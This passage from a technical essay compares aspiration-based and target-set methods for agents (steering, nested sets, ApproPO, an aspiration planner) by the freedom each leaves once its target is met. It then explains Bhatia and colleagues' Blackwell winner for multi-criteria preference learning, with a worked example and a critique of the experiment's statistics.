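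ApproPO maximizes in every training round, although its weaker oracle, like the half-space condition, only requires a policy above a threshold. The aspiration planner also searches for reference policies by direction, but it evaluates them in its model, so the agent may never carry one out in full. An agent that learned these policies by trial and error would lose this advantage, because it would have to carry them out to evaluate them.

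The methods also differ in what the agent may do once it has met its target.

| Method | Where it optimizes | Freedom that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, with a fixed target | Outside the target, if the designer uses optimal steering policies | Any action while the average is inside |
| Nested sets | In choosing the target and in steering | Random exploration while the average is inside |
| ApproPO | In every training round | None after training, apart from the random draw of a policy |
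| Aspiration planner | In its model, for some choices of reference policies | A free candidate action at every step |

Steering leaves the agent the most freedom because it allows any behavior inside the target, including maximizing some other quantity. This freedom therefore makes the agent safer only if the designer also specifies how to use it. The planner assigns its free candidate a probability that keeps the expected total of the current episode in the aspiration set. If that set touches the feasibility set only at the boundary, the agent loses this freedom and can take only actions that a maximizer could have chosen.

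### Where target sets come from

So far we have assumed that the designer knows where to draw the boundary of the target set. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) use a target set to combine people's judgments when they compare options on several criteria. Their motivating example has two driving policies, a comfortable one (A) and a fast one (B). In the example, most people prefer A to B overall, but a majority also prefers a random mixture of the two to either one. No single overall score can account for this if the mixture's score is a weighted average of the scores of A and B.

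Each criterion has its own probabilities that one option beats another. Comparing two mixtures of options gives a vector with one winning probability for each criterion, and the target set contains the acceptable vectors. The Blackwell winner is the mixture that minimizes the greatest distance between this vector and the target set, over all the mixtures it might be compared with. Unlike Blackwell's game, this one has only one round, so the player cannot correct errors later. With one criterion and the target "wins at least half the time", the definition gives the von Neumann winner, a mixture that no other option beats more than half the time.

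Suppose 65 percent of people find A more comfortable than B and 65 percent find B faster than A. If the target requires a winning probability of at least 0.4 on both criteria, every mixture that chooses A with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 meets it, so all of these mixtures are Blackwell winners. If the target requires at least 0.5 on both, no mixture meets it. The only Blackwell winner is then the mixture that chooses A and B with equal probability, if distance from the target is measured by the larger of the two shortfalls. It falls short by 0.075 on each criterion.

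Every weighting of the criteria corresponds to some target set, but Bhatia and colleagues prove that some target sets produce winners that no weighting can single out. If the target set is convex, finding the winner from data is a convex optimization problem. With d options and k criteria, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d²k/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the number of comparisons grows only linearly with k. Their target sets have no upper limits, because a higher winning probability is always acceptable. In this respect they resemble Simon's aspiration levels more than the fruit errand.

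Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated driving policies. Fifty people compared the policies overall and on five criteria, including predictability, speed and collision risk. Policy C won the overall comparison and came first under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried, including the average of the weights people reported. The researchers had fixed two target sets before collecting the data. The first emphasized low collision risk, and the second added a linear trade-off between collision risk and aggressiveness. They computed a Blackwell winner for each set and asked 41 more people to compare these winners with the original policies.

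The mixture from the first target set lost to C, which 71 percent of people preferred. The mixture from the second set beat C, with 66 percent preferring the mixture. Bhatia and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for this second result, but their hypothesis was that at least one of the two mixtures would win. A standard correction for two attempts doubles the p-value to 0.06, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

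The two mixtures came from the same data and method and differed only in the target set. The researchers chose both sets without looking at the data, so they could not have known from the procedure which would do better. They leave open whether choosing a good target set can be automated.
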